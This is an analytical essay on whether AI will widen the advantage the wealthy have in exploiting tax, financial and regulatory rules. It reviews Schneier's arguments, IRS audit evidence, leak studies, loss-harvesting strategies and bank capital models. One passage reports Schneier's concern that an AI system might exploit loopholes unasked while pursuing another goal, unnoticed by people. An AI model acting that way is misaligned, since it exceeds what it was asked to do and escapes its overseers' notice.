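# Will AI help the rich exploit tax, financial and regulatory rules more than it helps everyone else?

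## What is claimed and how to judge it

Tax codes, financial regulations and business licensing rules run to thousands of pages in most rich countries. People and firms that can pay for expert advice often do better under these rules than those that cannot, because experts know where the gaps are. Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now read and compare the same rules and suggest ways to navigate them. Writers disagree about who will gain. Some expect AI to enlarge the advantage the wealthy already have, while others expect it to give everyone the kind of adviser that only the wealthy could afford.

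### Avoidance, evasion and the line between them

Tax evasion means reducing tax by breaking the law. According to Tax Research UK (2023), people usually do this by making a false declaration or none at all. A builder who takes cash and leaves it off his tax return evades tax. Tax avoidance means reducing tax through arrangements that follow the letter of the law, or arguably do. For years, American technology companies assigned their intellectual property to foreign subsidiaries and passed the profits through Irish and Dutch companies to places with little or no tax. This arrangement, which advisers called the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", did not require them to hide any income.

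A loophole is a gap or ambiguity in a rule that lets someone comply with its text while defeating its purpose. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who lectures on public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School, gives a small example in *Hacking the Tax Code* (2020). In 2017, Congress passed a law that capped the deduction for property taxes starting in 2018. Some homeowners noticed that they could pay their 2018 bill before the end of 2017 and deduct it under the old rules.

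Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a business so that a lighter rule applies while the underlying activity stays the same. For example, US law once barred banks from paying interest on checking accounts. In the 1970s some banks began to offer interest-bearing savings accounts with "negotiable orders of withdrawal", slips of paper that customers could use exactly like checks. *Book Bite*, Schneier's summary of his 2023 book *A Hacker's Mind*, includes these NOW accounts among its financial examples of people following rules while subverting them.

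The homeowners who prepaid could not be sure that the trick worked. Days before the end of 2017, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, announced that it mostly did not, because the deduction was allowed only where the local authority had already assessed the tax that year. Larger arrangements can stay in doubt for much longer, until a court rules. A United Nations paper (2014) on tax evasion says the borderline is hard to draw in particular cases because interpreting and applying tax law involves subjective judgement, and because conduct that is a crime in one country may be lawful in another. Many countries also let judges or officials look past the wording of the law, so a taxpayer can comply with the wording and still lose. The glossary in the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2012) defines "abuse of law" as formal compliance that is incompatible with the law's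 spirit.

A taxpayer who loses normally has to pay the tax with interest and perhaps a penalty. It is evasion only if there was deceit, such as a backdated contract or a transaction that never took place. When the taxpayer files the return, the same plan may be valid, invalid or criminal, and its designer may not know which. The Global Anticorruption Blog (2014) observed that people use "avoidance", "evasion" and "abuse" sometimes for lawful acts and sometimes for unlawful ones, and that only "tax fraud" has a settled meaning. Totals from different publications may therefore measure different things under the same name.

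### Schneier's argument: loopholes as software flaws

The best-known version of the pessimistic claim is Schneier's, which starts by comparing a tax code to software. A tax code turns a person's financial information into an amount of tax, much as a program turns inputs into outputs, and both have bugs. Most bugs in a tax code are useless to anyone. For example, a drafting error in the 2017 law classed military death benefits as earned income, and bereaved families received surprise bills of $10,000 or more. The Double Irish, however, was what security researchers call a vulnerability, a flaw that someone can use deliberately. More complex tax codes tend to have more vulnerabilities, because these often arise where provisions interact. Schneier (2021), in *The Coming AI Hackers*, put US tax statutes at about 2,600 pages, or about 70,000 with regulations and rulings.

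Thousands of tax lawyers and accountants already search those pages for loopholes. Schneier, describing his book, says the wealthy benefit most because they can buy the expertise to find a loophole, have more to gain from using it, and can influence the officials who decide whether it stays open. In Marketplace's *Inside the "Hacker" Culture of the Rich and Powerful*, he said the rich employ attorneys to make sure that their discoveries count as legal and that nobody fixes them. But *The Hacking of Organizational Systems* quotes him as saying that the wealthy are no better at this than others and are merely "less likely to be punished". The difference matters because, if AI makes expertise cheap, it could erode an advantage in finding loopholes but would do much less to reduce an advantage in avoiding punishment for using them.

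Schneier argued in 2021 that AI changes the speed, scale and scope of the search for loopholes, and by the time of the book he had added sophistication. Speed means that a machine might do in hours what takes people months. Scale is how widely someone can use a loophole after finding it. Scope grows as institutions give AI systems a role in more decisions, so that a flaw in one system does more damage. Sophistication refers to schemes that combine too many rules, perhaps from several countries, for a human adviser to keep track of. Legislatures still work at the same pace as before. The standard example in Schneier (2026), *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, is carried interest, the US rule that lets investment managers pay the lower capital-gains rate on income that is largely payment for their work. Several administrations have tried to end it, but lobbyists have preserved it for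 decades.

His confidence has risen over time. In 2020 and 2021 he called the idea science fiction, "but not stupid science fiction", and expected the ambiguity of tax law to keep human lawyers in work for the foreseeable future. By May 2026 he was confident that the major investment banks were already running AI over tax codes in secret. He inferred this from how well the models find flaws in software, but he offered no direct evidence, and outsiders could hardly check the claim. *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (Schneier, 2026), an essay from November, says that the trends have begun. It distinguishes between a person telling an AI system to find loopholes and a system using one unasked while pursuing some other goal. He thinks the second is worse, since people might never notice it. The distinction matters less for the question of who gains, because in both cases the saving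 goes to whoever set the goal.

One weakness in the comparison with software is that a computer executes whatever the code permits, whereas a tax scheme works only if officials and judges accept it. A reader made a similar point in a comment on Schneier's *New Book*, the 2022 post announcing *A Hacker's Mind*, arguing that a loophole that survives audit or trial is a legitimate part of the rules and that its finder simply understood them better. Schneier agreed, and said that the same is true of hackers and code. Another commenter, Nick Levinson, predicted that AI would produce too many false leads to be useful, because legal validity depends on how adjudicators react. In his 2026 essay on Mythos, Schneier concedes that many of the AI's tricks will fail and leaves it to attorneys and accountants to verify the rest, justify them and sell them to wealthy clients. If he is right about that,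 clients will still have to pay for human lawyers, and people who can afford them will still have an advantage.

AI systems that find loopholes could also test a tax bill for them before legislators vote on it. In 2021 Schneier expected defence to win in the end, after a dangerous period in which AI is used to find loopholes in laws already in force. But he worries about who will own the AI. *Will AI Hack Our Democracy?* (Schneier, 2023) predicted that the AI that finds the new loopholes will belong to a multinational financial corporation and work for its clients.

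### The case that AI levels the field

Suppose a specialist tax lawyer charges $1,000 an hour and a problem takes twenty hours. Someone who could save $2 million will readily pay the $20,000, but someone who could save only $3,000 won't call the lawyer. If an AI system supplies most of the same advice for the price of a monthly subscription, the rich client saves a fee that was small compared with the tax saved, while the other person gets help that wasn't worth buying before. The rich may also have fewer ways left to save tax, because they have paid people to look for them for decades.

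The tax scholars Soled and Galler write in *Tax Advice and AI* that until recently taxpayers either bought costly professional advice or did their own research and hoped they were right, whereas AI now offers guidance at little or no cost. A tax attorney who has built AI tools for people in debt to the IRS told Law360 that small refund claims historically went unfiled because a professional's fee was out of proportion to the recovery, and that technology "changes that math". Tax Notes (2023) applied the argument to advisers, saying that a small firm using AI could match a large firm's service while keeping its overheads lower.

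Some people have used AI or automated services to contest official demands for money. Johnson (2026), in *Some thoughts after using AI to help with taxes*, describes an IRS letter demanding more tax for an earlier year. With AI's help, he traced the problem to a missing purchase price on some shares he had sold, successfully disputed the notice, and then claimed a sizable refund by carrying over old losses. Schneier's own 2021 essay gives another example. DoNotPay, a free automated service, had helped motorists overturn hundreds of thousands of parking tickets in cities such as London and New York. Schneier cited it to illustrate scale, but it helped ordinary drivers at the expense of city authorities.

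Much of this evidence concerns people claiming what the law plainly gives them. Such claims can narrow the gap, but they are weak evidence about loopholes. *AI, Other Innovations, Bring Tax-Avoidance Options to the Masses* (VISTA Today, 2024), which draws on Jon Sindreu's reporting in the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that technology, including AI, was bringing the tax-avoidance products of the very rich to average investors. One was a fund, launched in 2022, that offers an alternative to short-term government debt without paying out interest income. But an investor needs savings to use it, and an employee who lives on a salary has little to rearrange to avoid tax.

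Cheap advice can also be wrong. CPA Practice Advisor's *People Are Using AI to Do Their Taxes*, from June 2026, warns that nobody checks an AI system's answer before it goes to the IRS. The accountants who read that publication stand to gain from the warning, just as the attorney in Law360 stands to gain from the promise, but that doesn't make either claim false.

Schneier grants part of the opposing case. In a round-table contribution of November 2026, listed in Schneier on Security's *Essays in the Category "AI and Large Language Models"*, he writes that AI could give people greater access to justice, and that the outcome depends mostly on the economic system around the technology. Both camps expect expertise to become cheaper. They disagree about whether a lack of expertise was what held everyone else back, or whether the wealthy will keep their lead because they also have assets to rearrange,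 money for long disputes and influence with legislators.

### Five statements to test

The pessimistic claim bundles together five statements, and evidence could overturn any of them separately.

1. *Resources already buy more from complicated rules.* This would be in trouble if people with the same income and assets paid about the same tax whatever they spent on advice. It would also weaken if the rich owed their low rates chiefly to provisions that legislators wrote for them on purpose. Schneier mentions one from the 2017 law, an exemption so large that fewer than 1 in 1,000 estates pay estate tax. No one has to search for that, so a better search adds nothing. Audits of the rich bear on the matter too, though auditors record only what they manage to detect.

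2. *AI can do the work.* The work is to devise a scheme, meaning a series of steps that uses one or more loopholes to reach a stated goal, to check that it would survive a challenge, and to fit it to a client. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, report that a language model identified an apparently novel tax strategy. The statement fails if experienced tax lawyers, judging such schemes without knowing who or what devised them, reject nearly all, or if sorting the good from the bad costs as much as inventing them by hand.

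3. *Unequal access to capable systems lasts long enough to matter.* When the AI company Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected companies in April 2026, the gap looked wide. Yet Schneier points out that the UK's AI Security Institute found a model already on general release, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, comparable at finding software flaws, and that the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. Nobody should assume that tax work follows the same pattern. A short lag for ordinary users would count against the statement, but how short depends on the loophole. A head start of a month is worth little with carried interest, which has stayed open for decades. With the property-tax prepayment it would have been worth everything, because the opportunity lasted days.

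4. *Better systems yield gains that ordinary users and authorities do not offset.* Ordinary users might get nearly as much out of cheap AI as the wealthy get out of the best. Alternatively, authorities might use AI to close loopholes, by changing or reinterpreting the rules, about as fast as advisers open them. Either finding would undo the statement. A fair test has to count savings after any audit or trial, since a deduction that the IRS later disallows is no gain.

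5. *The gains become power.* Here the worry is that a few people come to control a growing share of wealth, law and government. Saved tax can pay for lobbying, and Schneier expects AI to help lobbyists slip favourable clauses into bills. It can also pay for yachts. If avoidance by the wealthy rose for years while their share of wealth and their success in shaping laws stayed flat, the statement would look wrong.

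The claim depends on some of the five more than others. If AI cannot do the work, the rest of the claim fails. If everyone had the same AI system, a person with $50 million in shares would still have more assets to rearrange than a nurse on a salary, so equal access would weaken the claim without refuting it. The gap in money could also widen a great deal without giving the rich more power.

### Three outcomes that people confuse

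"AI helps the rich more" can mean that people exploit the rules more overall, that the gap between what rich and ordinary people save by exploiting them widens in dollars, or that this gap widens as a share of income. These measures can move in different directions. For example, an invented town has one wealthy resident, who earns $10 million a year, and 1,000 ordinary residents, who earn $50,000 each. The table shows what they save through loopholes.

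| Situation | Each ordinary resident saves | The wealthy resident saves | Total saved | Gap in money | Gap as share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $500 (1%) | $500,000 (5%) | $1,000,000 | $499,500 | 4 points |
| Everyone gets better AI | $2,000 (4%) | $600,000 (6%) | $2,600,000 | $598,000 | 2 points |
| Authorities stop only the mass-market schemes | $0 (0%) | $550,000 (5.5%) | $550,000 | $550,000 | 5.5 points |

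When everyone gets better AI, total exploitation and the gap in money between the rich and everyone else both rise, but the gap as a share of income halves. This result can support either an optimistic or a pessimistic view, depending on which measure is used. When authorities stop only the mass-market schemes, total exploitation falls by almost half, which a finance ministry would report as a success, but both gaps widen.

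Which figure to use depends on the concern. The total measures what the treasury loses. The gap as a share of income comes closest to most people's idea of fairness between taxpayers. The gap in dollars is a better guide to political influence, because lobbyists and litigators don't set their fees as a percentage of a client's income.

None of the three shows who ends up better off once the government replaces the lost revenue. With better AI for everyone, the treasury in this town loses an extra $1.6 million. If the government recovers that money equally from all 1,001 residents, each pays about $1,600, and an ordinary resident who saved an extra $1,500 is about $100 worse off. If it recovers the money in proportion to income, the same resident pays about $1,330 and is about $170 better off, while the wealthy resident, who saved an extra $100,000, pays about $267,000.

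## Measuring who gains from complicated rules today

To tell whether AI widens the gap between what rich and ordinary people gain from complicated rules, we have to know how wide that gap is now. No real country has exact figures for what each resident saves, as the invented town did. People who hide income don't disclose how much they hide, and tax returns don't show how much tax people legally avoided.

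The IRS audits randomly chosen taxpayers, so its results can be used to compare how much the rich and everyone else misreport. The results are good for most of the population, but they badly understate misreporting by the very rich.

### What random audits find

The fullest study of the problem, by economists at the IRS and several universities, is *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025). It pooled random audits of 105,167 American taxpayers for the tax years 2006 to 2013, including 12,003 people in the top 1% by reported income. Auditors found that Americans had left out 4.0% of their true income, meaning the income they reported plus what the auditors found missing. The rate was 4–5% through most of the income distribution but fell sharply inside the top 0.1%. It was only 0.6% in the top 0.01%, which, taken at face value, would mean that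 the richest taxpayers underreported the smallest share of their income.

The IRS also audits people it has reason to suspect, and those audits provide a check on the random ones. Between 2007 and 2013 it audited about 17% of the top 0.01% each year, and its auditors recommended an extra $967 million a year in tax from that group. Even if the other 83% had paid everything they owed, the group would have underpaid by at least 1.2%. The random audits implied less than 0.05%, so they must have missed some of the unpaid tax.

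Guyton and colleagues call everything the auditors found "evasion", including honest mistakes and legal positions that a taxpayer might successfully defend, so "under-reporting" is the safer term. Their figures also use the auditor's first recommendation, before any appeal. In the IRS's non-random audits, taxpayers in the bottom 90% disputed 10–20% of the extra tax, while those in the top 0.01% disputed more than half of it. Presumably those at the top won some of their disputes, so the figures for them include some money they did not owe.

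### Where the missing income was

Some of it was in foreign bank accounts. In 2008 the US government began a crackdown in which Swiss and other banks turned over records on American clients, and the IRS let people who came forward pay penalties and avoid prosecution. Guyton and colleagues examined the tax returns of 50,020 people who joined this disclosure programme and 31,752 others who reported an account in a tax haven for the first time between 2009 and 2011. Nearly 7% of the top 0.01% were in one of these groups.

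The IRS had randomly audited 187 of these first-time reporters before they disclosed their accounts, and auditors had flagged fewer than five for an undeclared foreign account. The sample is small, and for the earlier years auditors weren't specifically checking for such accounts. But so few detections are what one would expect, because auditors at the time worked from the return, the taxpayer's own records and reports from American employers and banks. Foreign banks did not begin reporting to the IRS until 2014.

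Private businesses called pass-throughs hid more income. The government taxes their profits as the owners' income rather than the firm's. An owner's return shows only the owner's share, so an auditor has to audit the business as well to check it. In random audits, auditors found under-reported pass-through income for only about 4% of owners, and they very rarely examined the books of large firms. This matters little for most people, since the bottom 90% get less than 5% of their income from pass-throughs, but the highest earners get about 45% of theirs from them. As a result, the auditors examined nearly all of a typical employee's income but little more than half of a very rich person's.

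The best evidence on what auditors of individuals miss in pass-through income comes from a separate IRS programme. It randomly audited 4,515 S corporations, a common type of pass-through company that often has a single owner, for 2003 and 2004. These firms had under-reported 19.5% of their true net income, more than two-thirds of it by overstating deductions. Auditors of individuals had detected a rate of under 5% for pass-through income.

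Auditors found under-reporting of about 30% at smaller S corporations whose owners were between the 90th and 99.5th percentiles, many of them self-employed doctors, lawyers and other professionals. They found only about 5% at large S corporations with owners in the top 0.1%, so the audits don't show that the richest owners cheat most. Large firms may be more careful, or routine audits may miss under-reporting in businesses such as chains of car dealerships. Guyton and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because the owners of those large firms were the most likely to have joined a captive-insurance scheme that the IRS regards as abusive. More audits would help to settle the question, but the IRS has been doing fewer. In 2019 it audited about 0.05% of partnerships and S corporations, compared with 0.37% of individuals with incomes between $1 and $25,000.

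### How much the correction changes

Auditors missed some income, but it is hard to determine how much, so Guyton and colleagues added estimates of offshore and pass-through income to the audit results under three sets of assumptions. The offshore estimate starts from how much Americans were estimated to hold in tax havens in 2007, assumes that they hid most of it and that it earned a taxable return, and divides the resulting income among income groups. The pass-through estimate applies a rate of under-reporting to business profits and also divides the result among income groups.

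| | Audits alone | Low | Benchmark | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed American wealth in tax havens | – | $750 billion | $1,058 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Assumed under-reporting of pass-through business income | – | 19.5% | 20% | 26% |
| Top 1%'s share of all under-reported income | 11.4% | 20.7% | 33.0% | 44.2% |
| Top 0.01%'s share of all under-reported income | 0.6% | 2.1% | 7.5% | 14.5% |
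| Part of its own income that the top 1% under-reports | 2.3% | 5.6% | 9.2% | 14.9% |

The correction raises the top 1%'s share of under-reported income by between 9 and 33 percentage points. The low estimate is less damning than people who cite the study tend to suggest, because it implies that the top 1% under-report about the same proportion of their income as everyone else, though still more money per person.

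More income goes unreported through private businesses than through offshore accounts. On the benchmark assumptions, pass-through owners under-reported about $130 billion for 2007 and holders of offshore accounts about $60 billion. Since then, governments have made offshore accounts much harder to hide, while pass-throughs have grown and the IRS has audited fewer of them. The figures describe a period that ended in 2013, and private businesses probably account for a larger share today.

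News stories often quote an older version of the paper. Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2021) first circulated it under the same title and estimated that unreported income rose from 7% of true income in the bottom half of the distribution to more than 20% in the top 1%. In the 2025 version, the benchmark estimate is about 10% in the bottom 90% and 16% at the 99th percentile, above which it stays level or falls. (These percentages are higher than those in the table because they include a further official allowance for income that auditors missed.) The contrast between the top and everyone else has shrunk, but sophisticated under-reporting that random auditors seldom detect makes up about 6 percentage points of the top 1%'s rate in both versions.

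### The dispute with Auten and Splinter

Much of the argument about the 2021 version concerned that further allowance. The most thorough auditors in the IRS's random audits find about three times as much as the average auditor. The agency therefore estimates how much would have turned up if a thorough auditor had examined every taxpayer, a method called detection-controlled estimation. The method is designed to produce a national total and offers little help in dividing that total between rich and poor.

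The 2021 paper allocated undetected under-reporting by multiplying the amount detected for each person by a fixed factor, most often about 3.4. In May 2021 two government economists, Gerald Auten and David Splinter, objected that this inflates the figures at the top. They argued that someone with a large detected amount has probably already had a thorough audit, so there is little left to find. Multiplying that amount by 3.4 invents income, which may push the person into the top 1%. Auten and Splinter proposed factors that fall from 8 for people with very little detected under-reporting to 1 for people with the most. They also thought that 15% was a better guess than 20% for pass-through income, and that the paper had placed too much of it at the top.

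Reck, Risch and Zucman (2021), in *Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter*, accepted the point about thorough auditors but replied that a fixed factor also gives too little to people who had a lax auditor. Suppose a tenth of auditors find everything and the rest find a fifth of what is there. Together they find 28%, which implies a factor of about 3.6. The right factor is 1 for people who had a thorough auditor and 5 for the others, so 3.6 is too high for the first group and too low for the second. Reck, Risch and Zucman then tried sliding factors on the real data. When they applied them to each person's total income, the top 1%'s rate went down, as the critics had said. When they applied them separately to each type of income, which is closer to how the IRS does it, the rate stayed about the same or went up.

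Audits of S corporations, a type of pass-through business, had produced a published under-reporting rate of 12–16%. That calculation counted losses as positive numbers when adding up total income, which made the total larger and the rate smaller. A reanalysis that divided by net income instead gave a rate of 19%.

The S Corporation Association, which lobbies for the businesses in question, wrote in *Give FATCA a Chance* (2021) that "much, if not all" of the newly found tax gap disappears once the errors are corrected. That claim goes further than Auten and Splinter's criticism. According to Reck and colleagues, the two disputed how much of the offshore and pass-through income belonged to top earners, but never that random audits were missing a good deal of it.

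They had a point on that question. The 2025 version no longer uses the fixed factors, and Guyton and colleagues now say that methods of this kind rest on assumptions without empirical support. They show that the rate for the top 0.1% changes by about 10 percentage points depending on how the undetected income is divided. With that income included, they put the top 1%'s share of all under-reporting between 21.9% and 39.4%. *Income Inequality in the United States* (Auten and Splinter, 2024) uses a constant share of about 18%, which is now only a few points below the low end of that range.

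The dispute gets so much attention because it bears on a larger one about whether American inequality has soared since 1980. In a reply posted on the blog Marginal Revolution (2020), Splinter called the treatment of under-reported income the most consequential difference between his figures and those of Piketty, Saez and Zucman. Both sides had relied on an older study co-written by the economist Joel Slemrod. In the Australian Financial Review's *What if the 1pc aren't getting that much richer?* (2024), Slemrod said he wasn't sure which side was citing it correctly, and that the paper was out of date anyway. For a baseline, the level in one period matters more than the trend since 1980, and the two sides have moved closer on the level.

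### Evidence from a leak

Leaked records can reveal tax evasion without relying on audits. *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman, 2019) used a list of clients that an employee had taken from HSBC's Swiss private bank, the Panama Papers, and records of people who had come forward under tax amnesties. It matched these to household wealth records in Norway, Sweden and Denmark, which are unusually good, to find out how rich each account holder was.

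Hidden wealth was far more concentrated than other wealth. The richest 0.01% of Scandinavian households, those with more than about $45 million, owned 52% of the offshore wealth in the HSBC list. Combined with an estimate of all Scandinavian offshore wealth, that pattern implies that this group evaded about 25% of the taxes it owed. Random audits in the same countries had detected evasion of less than 5% of taxes owed at every level of wealth.

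The 25% figure depends on HSBC's clients being typical of people who hid money in other banks, and on the estimate of the total, which comes from gaps in international financial statistics. If HSBC attracted unusually many very rich clients, the true figure is lower. Other evidence gives some support for the concentration. Guyton and colleagues, drawing partly on the Scandinavian results, assumed in their benchmark that the top 0.01% of Americans by income owned about 36% of hidden wealth. Data that foreign banks later sent to the IRS for 2015 to 2018 put that group's share of haven wealth at about 33%. The banks were reporting the accounts by then, so the data show who had money in havens but not who was still hiding it.

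The 25% figure also doesn't apply to the United States, or to the present. It is for the richest households by wealth, not income, in countries where most people's employers and banks report nearly everything to the tax authority. It also comes from a time when a Swiss account was still a good place to hide money.

### Legal avoidance: harvesting losses with borrowed money

None of these studies measures avoidance that an auditor would accept, which is much of what advisers sell. A fast-growing example in the United States is tax-loss harvesting. An investor who sells shares at a loss can subtract the loss from gains made elsewhere and pay tax only on the difference. The investor then buys something similar to stay in the market. The law disallows the loss if the replacement is substantially identical and the investor buys it within 30 days of the sale, but the investor can replace one bank's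 shares with another's. The investor also keeps the shares that have risen and pays no tax on those gains until selling.

An ordinary portfolio runs out of losses after a few years, because most shares eventually rise well above their purchase price. An investor can keep generating losses by borrowing. For example, an investor with $10 million could use it as security to hold $25 million of shares and sell short $15 million of others, which means borrowing those shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. The net stake in the market is still $10 million, but there are now $40 million of positions. Some will lose money in almost any year, because the short positions tend to lose when the market rises and the shares tend to lose when it falls.

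Suppose half of the positions on each side gain 10% over a year and half lose 10%. The investor breaks even before costs but can claim $2 million of losses while leaving $2 million of gains unrealized. The table compares this with two people who don't borrow. The rich investor has gains elsewhere that would otherwise be taxed at 23.8%, the top federal rate on long-term gains. The small investor has no other gains and deducts the loss from wages taxed at 22%.

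| Investor | Losses to claim | Tax saved this year | Saving as share of own money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 in shares, no borrowing | $500 | $110 | 1.1% |
| $10 million in shares, no borrowing | $500,000 | $119,000 | 1.2% |
| $10 million, with $25 million of shares and $15 million short | $2,000,000 | $476,000 | 4.8% |

Without borrowing, the technique is worth about the same share of each investor's money. Borrowing quadruples that share for the rich investor, but brokers don't lend on those terms against $10,000. Many small investors would gain less than the table shows, because their savings are in retirement accounts, where losses don't reduce taxes.

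The $476,000 is postponed tax, so counting all of it as savings overstates the gain. At a 5% interest rate, a ten-year delay is worth about $184,000, minus borrowing costs and the manager's fees. Some of the tax may never come due, because when an American dies, the law resets the purchase price of their shares to the current value, and the heirs owe nothing on the earlier rise. Legislators wrote that rule deliberately, and harvesting would be worth much less without it.

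Losses from ordinary harvesting can offset any amount of capital gains, but only $3,000 a year of wages and other ordinary income. A newer group of funds uses derivatives to get past that limit. According to *AQR's $7.6 Billion Delphi Plus Strategy Comes Under Treasury Scrutiny* (2026), the investment firm AQR's Delphi Plus strategy produces ordinary losses that investors can set against income such as salaries. In September 2026 the IRS described several trades that funds of this kind use. In one, a fund pairs a currency contract that yields ordinary income or loss with an opposite futures contract that yields capital gain or loss. If the currency contract loses money, investors can deduct the loss from highly taxed income, while the futures contract produces a gain that is taxed at a lower rate or that harvested losses can cancel. AQR says that it designs its strategies mainly to earn investment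 returns and that tax efficiency comes second.

Other products are useful only to people who already own shares that have gone up a lot. *Treasury Follows Through on "Too Good to Be True" ETF Tax Strategies* (Speck, 2026) describes one of them. An investor puts such shares into a new exchange-traded fund, which swaps them with a large bank or broker for different ones. The investor then holds a stake in a different portfolio, and nobody has reported a gain. The Treasury ruled that autumn that the simplest version is taxable, but variations may survive.

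It is harder to establish who buys these strategies than how they work. *Tax-slashing strategy popularized by largest hedge fund faces IRS crackdown* (Natarajan, 2026) describes the customers for AQR's strategy as wealthy people, and NPR's *Some of the super wealthy are plowing money into a tax loophole* (2026) describes millionaires and billionaires using harvesting to cut their tax to nothing. The firmest numbers are for assets. Delphi Plus held $7.6 billion and more than doubled in the first nine months of 2026, a period in which AQR introduced a share class with a 25% performance fee. But we can't tell from the assets how many people invested, since $7.6 billion could belong to 760 investors with $10 million each or to 7,600 with $1 million each. Measuring how much tax they saved would take tax returns linked to fund holdings, and for now legal avoidance of this kind is the biggest gap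 in the baseline.

A little evidence points the other way. The IRS's September notice also covers variants of the box spread, a set of options trades that produces something like interest without taxable interest income. The fund that VISTA Today's article presented as bringing tax avoidance to average investors offers much the same benefit. So these techniques do spread to less wealthy people, at least to those with savings outside a retirement account.

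### Banks that model their own risk

A capital requirement is the financial equivalent of a tax rate. It is the share of a bank's lending that must be funded with shareholders' money so that the bank can absorb losses. Banks would like to use less of this money because it is expensive. Under Basel II, the international rules that Germany adopted in 2007, a bank could use standard risk weights set by the regulator or, with permission, estimate the risk of its loans with its own models. The standard approach required €8 of capital for a €100 loan to a company without a credit rating. A bank that used its own model and rated the company as fairly safe might hold €5.

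Building such models and getting them approved was expensive for banks of any size, so the large ones did it and most small ones did not. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used German records of individual loans and found that banks using their own models systematically understated the risk of their loans. Those with the most to gain understated it most. A 2016 draft of the paper reported that the models had predicted default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage point below the actual rates, while estimates for loans under the standard approach showed no such error.

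Banks charged higher interest rates on the loans covered by their own models, although those models rated the loans as safer. This suggests that the people setting prices knew the loans were riskier than the banks reported to the regulator. It also makes the errors harder to explain as honest forecasting mistakes, which are especially likely just before a financial crisis. Large banks' capital requirements fell, and they increased their lending at the expense of smaller banks that had stayed with the standard rules.

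Of the baseline evidence, this study comes closest to isolating the role of expertise. German companies often borrow from several banks, so the study compares how banks under different rules rated the same borrower. To gain, the large banks needed a modelling department and a regulator who couldn't easily check its work, but not a special type of asset. Still, the study covers one country and one reform, and a bank that reports too low a risk is exploiting its regulator's ignorance as much as any gap in the rule.

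### Money that eligible people never claim

Poorer people lose money to complicated rules when they don't claim benefits they are clearly entitled to. The largest American example is the Earned Income Tax Credit, which the IRS pays to low-paid workers through their tax returns. It pays out more than $60 billion a year to over 20 million families, but about a fifth of eligible households don't claim it. In Britain, the consultancy Policy in Practice estimated in 2025 that people were leaving about £24 billion a year in benefits and discounted bills unclaimed. That figure comes from a model of who is entitled to what, and the firm sells services that help people claim, so it is only a rough estimate.

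Two sets of experiments suggest that complexity explains only part of this, and that better advice would not fix all of it. Bhargava and Manoli (2015), in *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, worked with the IRS to send letters to 35,050 people who had filed a return but not claimed the credit, even after one official reminder. They had left $26 million unclaimed, or about $740 each. The second letter brought in a substantial number of claims, and it brought in more when it was simplified or prominently showed how much money was at stake, so confusing paperwork was part of the problem for these people.

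Linos and colleagues (2022), in *Can Nudges Increase Take-Up of the EITC?*, ran six experiments in California with about a million observations, mostly aimed at people who might not file a return. They varied the wording, sender and medium of the messages, but no version made a detectable difference. A person who has already filled in a return may need only a clearer explanation, but one who has never filed may lack documents, time or trust in the tax authority, which a message doesn't supply.

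Money that a worker gets by claiming a tax credit affects the gap between rich and poor as much as money gained through a loophole, even though claiming the credit exploits no loophole. A $2,500 credit is 10% of a $25,000 income. By most estimates, that is a larger share of income than the top 1% gain by under-reporting what they earn.

### How much is expertise and how much is assets

To separate the effect of advice from the effect of what people own, an economist would compare people with the same income and assets but different advisers. Of this research, only the German bank study comes close to that design. Taken together, the studies still suggest that what people own matters more than most versions of the pessimistic claim imply.

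The strongest evidence comes from random audits. Americans fail to report about 0.2% of their wages, because employers send the figures to the IRS. Sole proprietors, such as a plumber or a hairdresser working alone, fail to report 37% of their business income. Few of them have a tax lawyer, but nobody else reports their income. In the bottom 99% of the income distribution, about 90% of income is wages and pensions, while at the very top about two-thirds comes from private businesses, capital gains and similar sources. Much of the advantage of the rich comes from this difference in income sources.

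Wealth alone would explain roughly a third of the richest Americans' share of hidden offshore wealth. The top 0.01% owned about 7% of wealth that was not hidden, so they would also have owned about 7% of hidden wealth if hiding money depended only on having it. In the offshore accounts that people disclosed after the crackdown, they owned 21%. Expertise is one possible explanation for the rest, and Guyton and colleagues offer a model in which concealment has a fixed cost that only large sums justify. But private banks turning away small clients, or a greater willingness among the richest to take risks, would produce the same pattern.

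The gains from harvesting divide in a similar way. Simple harvesting was worth about 1% of the portfolio to both the small and the large investor, so the gap between $110 and $119,000 comes entirely from the size of their portfolios. The increase from $119,000 to $476,000 comes from borrowing and from a manager who knows how to use it. Software already does much of the routine work in these accounts, but credit remains scarce.

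The advantage in money is large on every estimate. As a share of income, it may be large or close to nothing for the top 1% as a whole. That depends on how much income auditors missed, and nobody has measured legal avoidance across the whole population, which would settle the question. Expertise seems to have mattered most to the large German banks and, among individuals, to those with assets worth hiding or rearranging. If so, cheaper expertise would do most for people who own such assets but have found advisers too expensive, such as a dentist with an incorporated practice or a couple with a few hundred thousand dollars in shares. It would do less for a nurse, who has few such assets, or a billionaire, who can already afford advisers.

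## Working out whether cheaper expertise widens or narrows the gap

We can use a standard economic model to check whether cheaper advice would help people like the dentist most. The model is simple enough to work through with invented numbers, and the answer changes a good deal depending on what we assume about costs, disputes and enforcement.

### Deciding whether to hide income

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published the model in 1972. It deals with evasion. A taxpayer chooses how much income to leave off the return, and each hidden dollar is a bet. If the tax authority misses it, the taxpayer keeps the tax. If the authority finds it, the taxpayer pays a higher rate that includes a penalty. As Sandmo explains in *An Evasive Topic*, a later survey of the subject, it pays to hide some income whenever

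*t* > *p* × *θ*

where *t* is the tax rate, *p* is the chance of detection and *θ* is the rate that the taxpayer pays on income the authority discovers.

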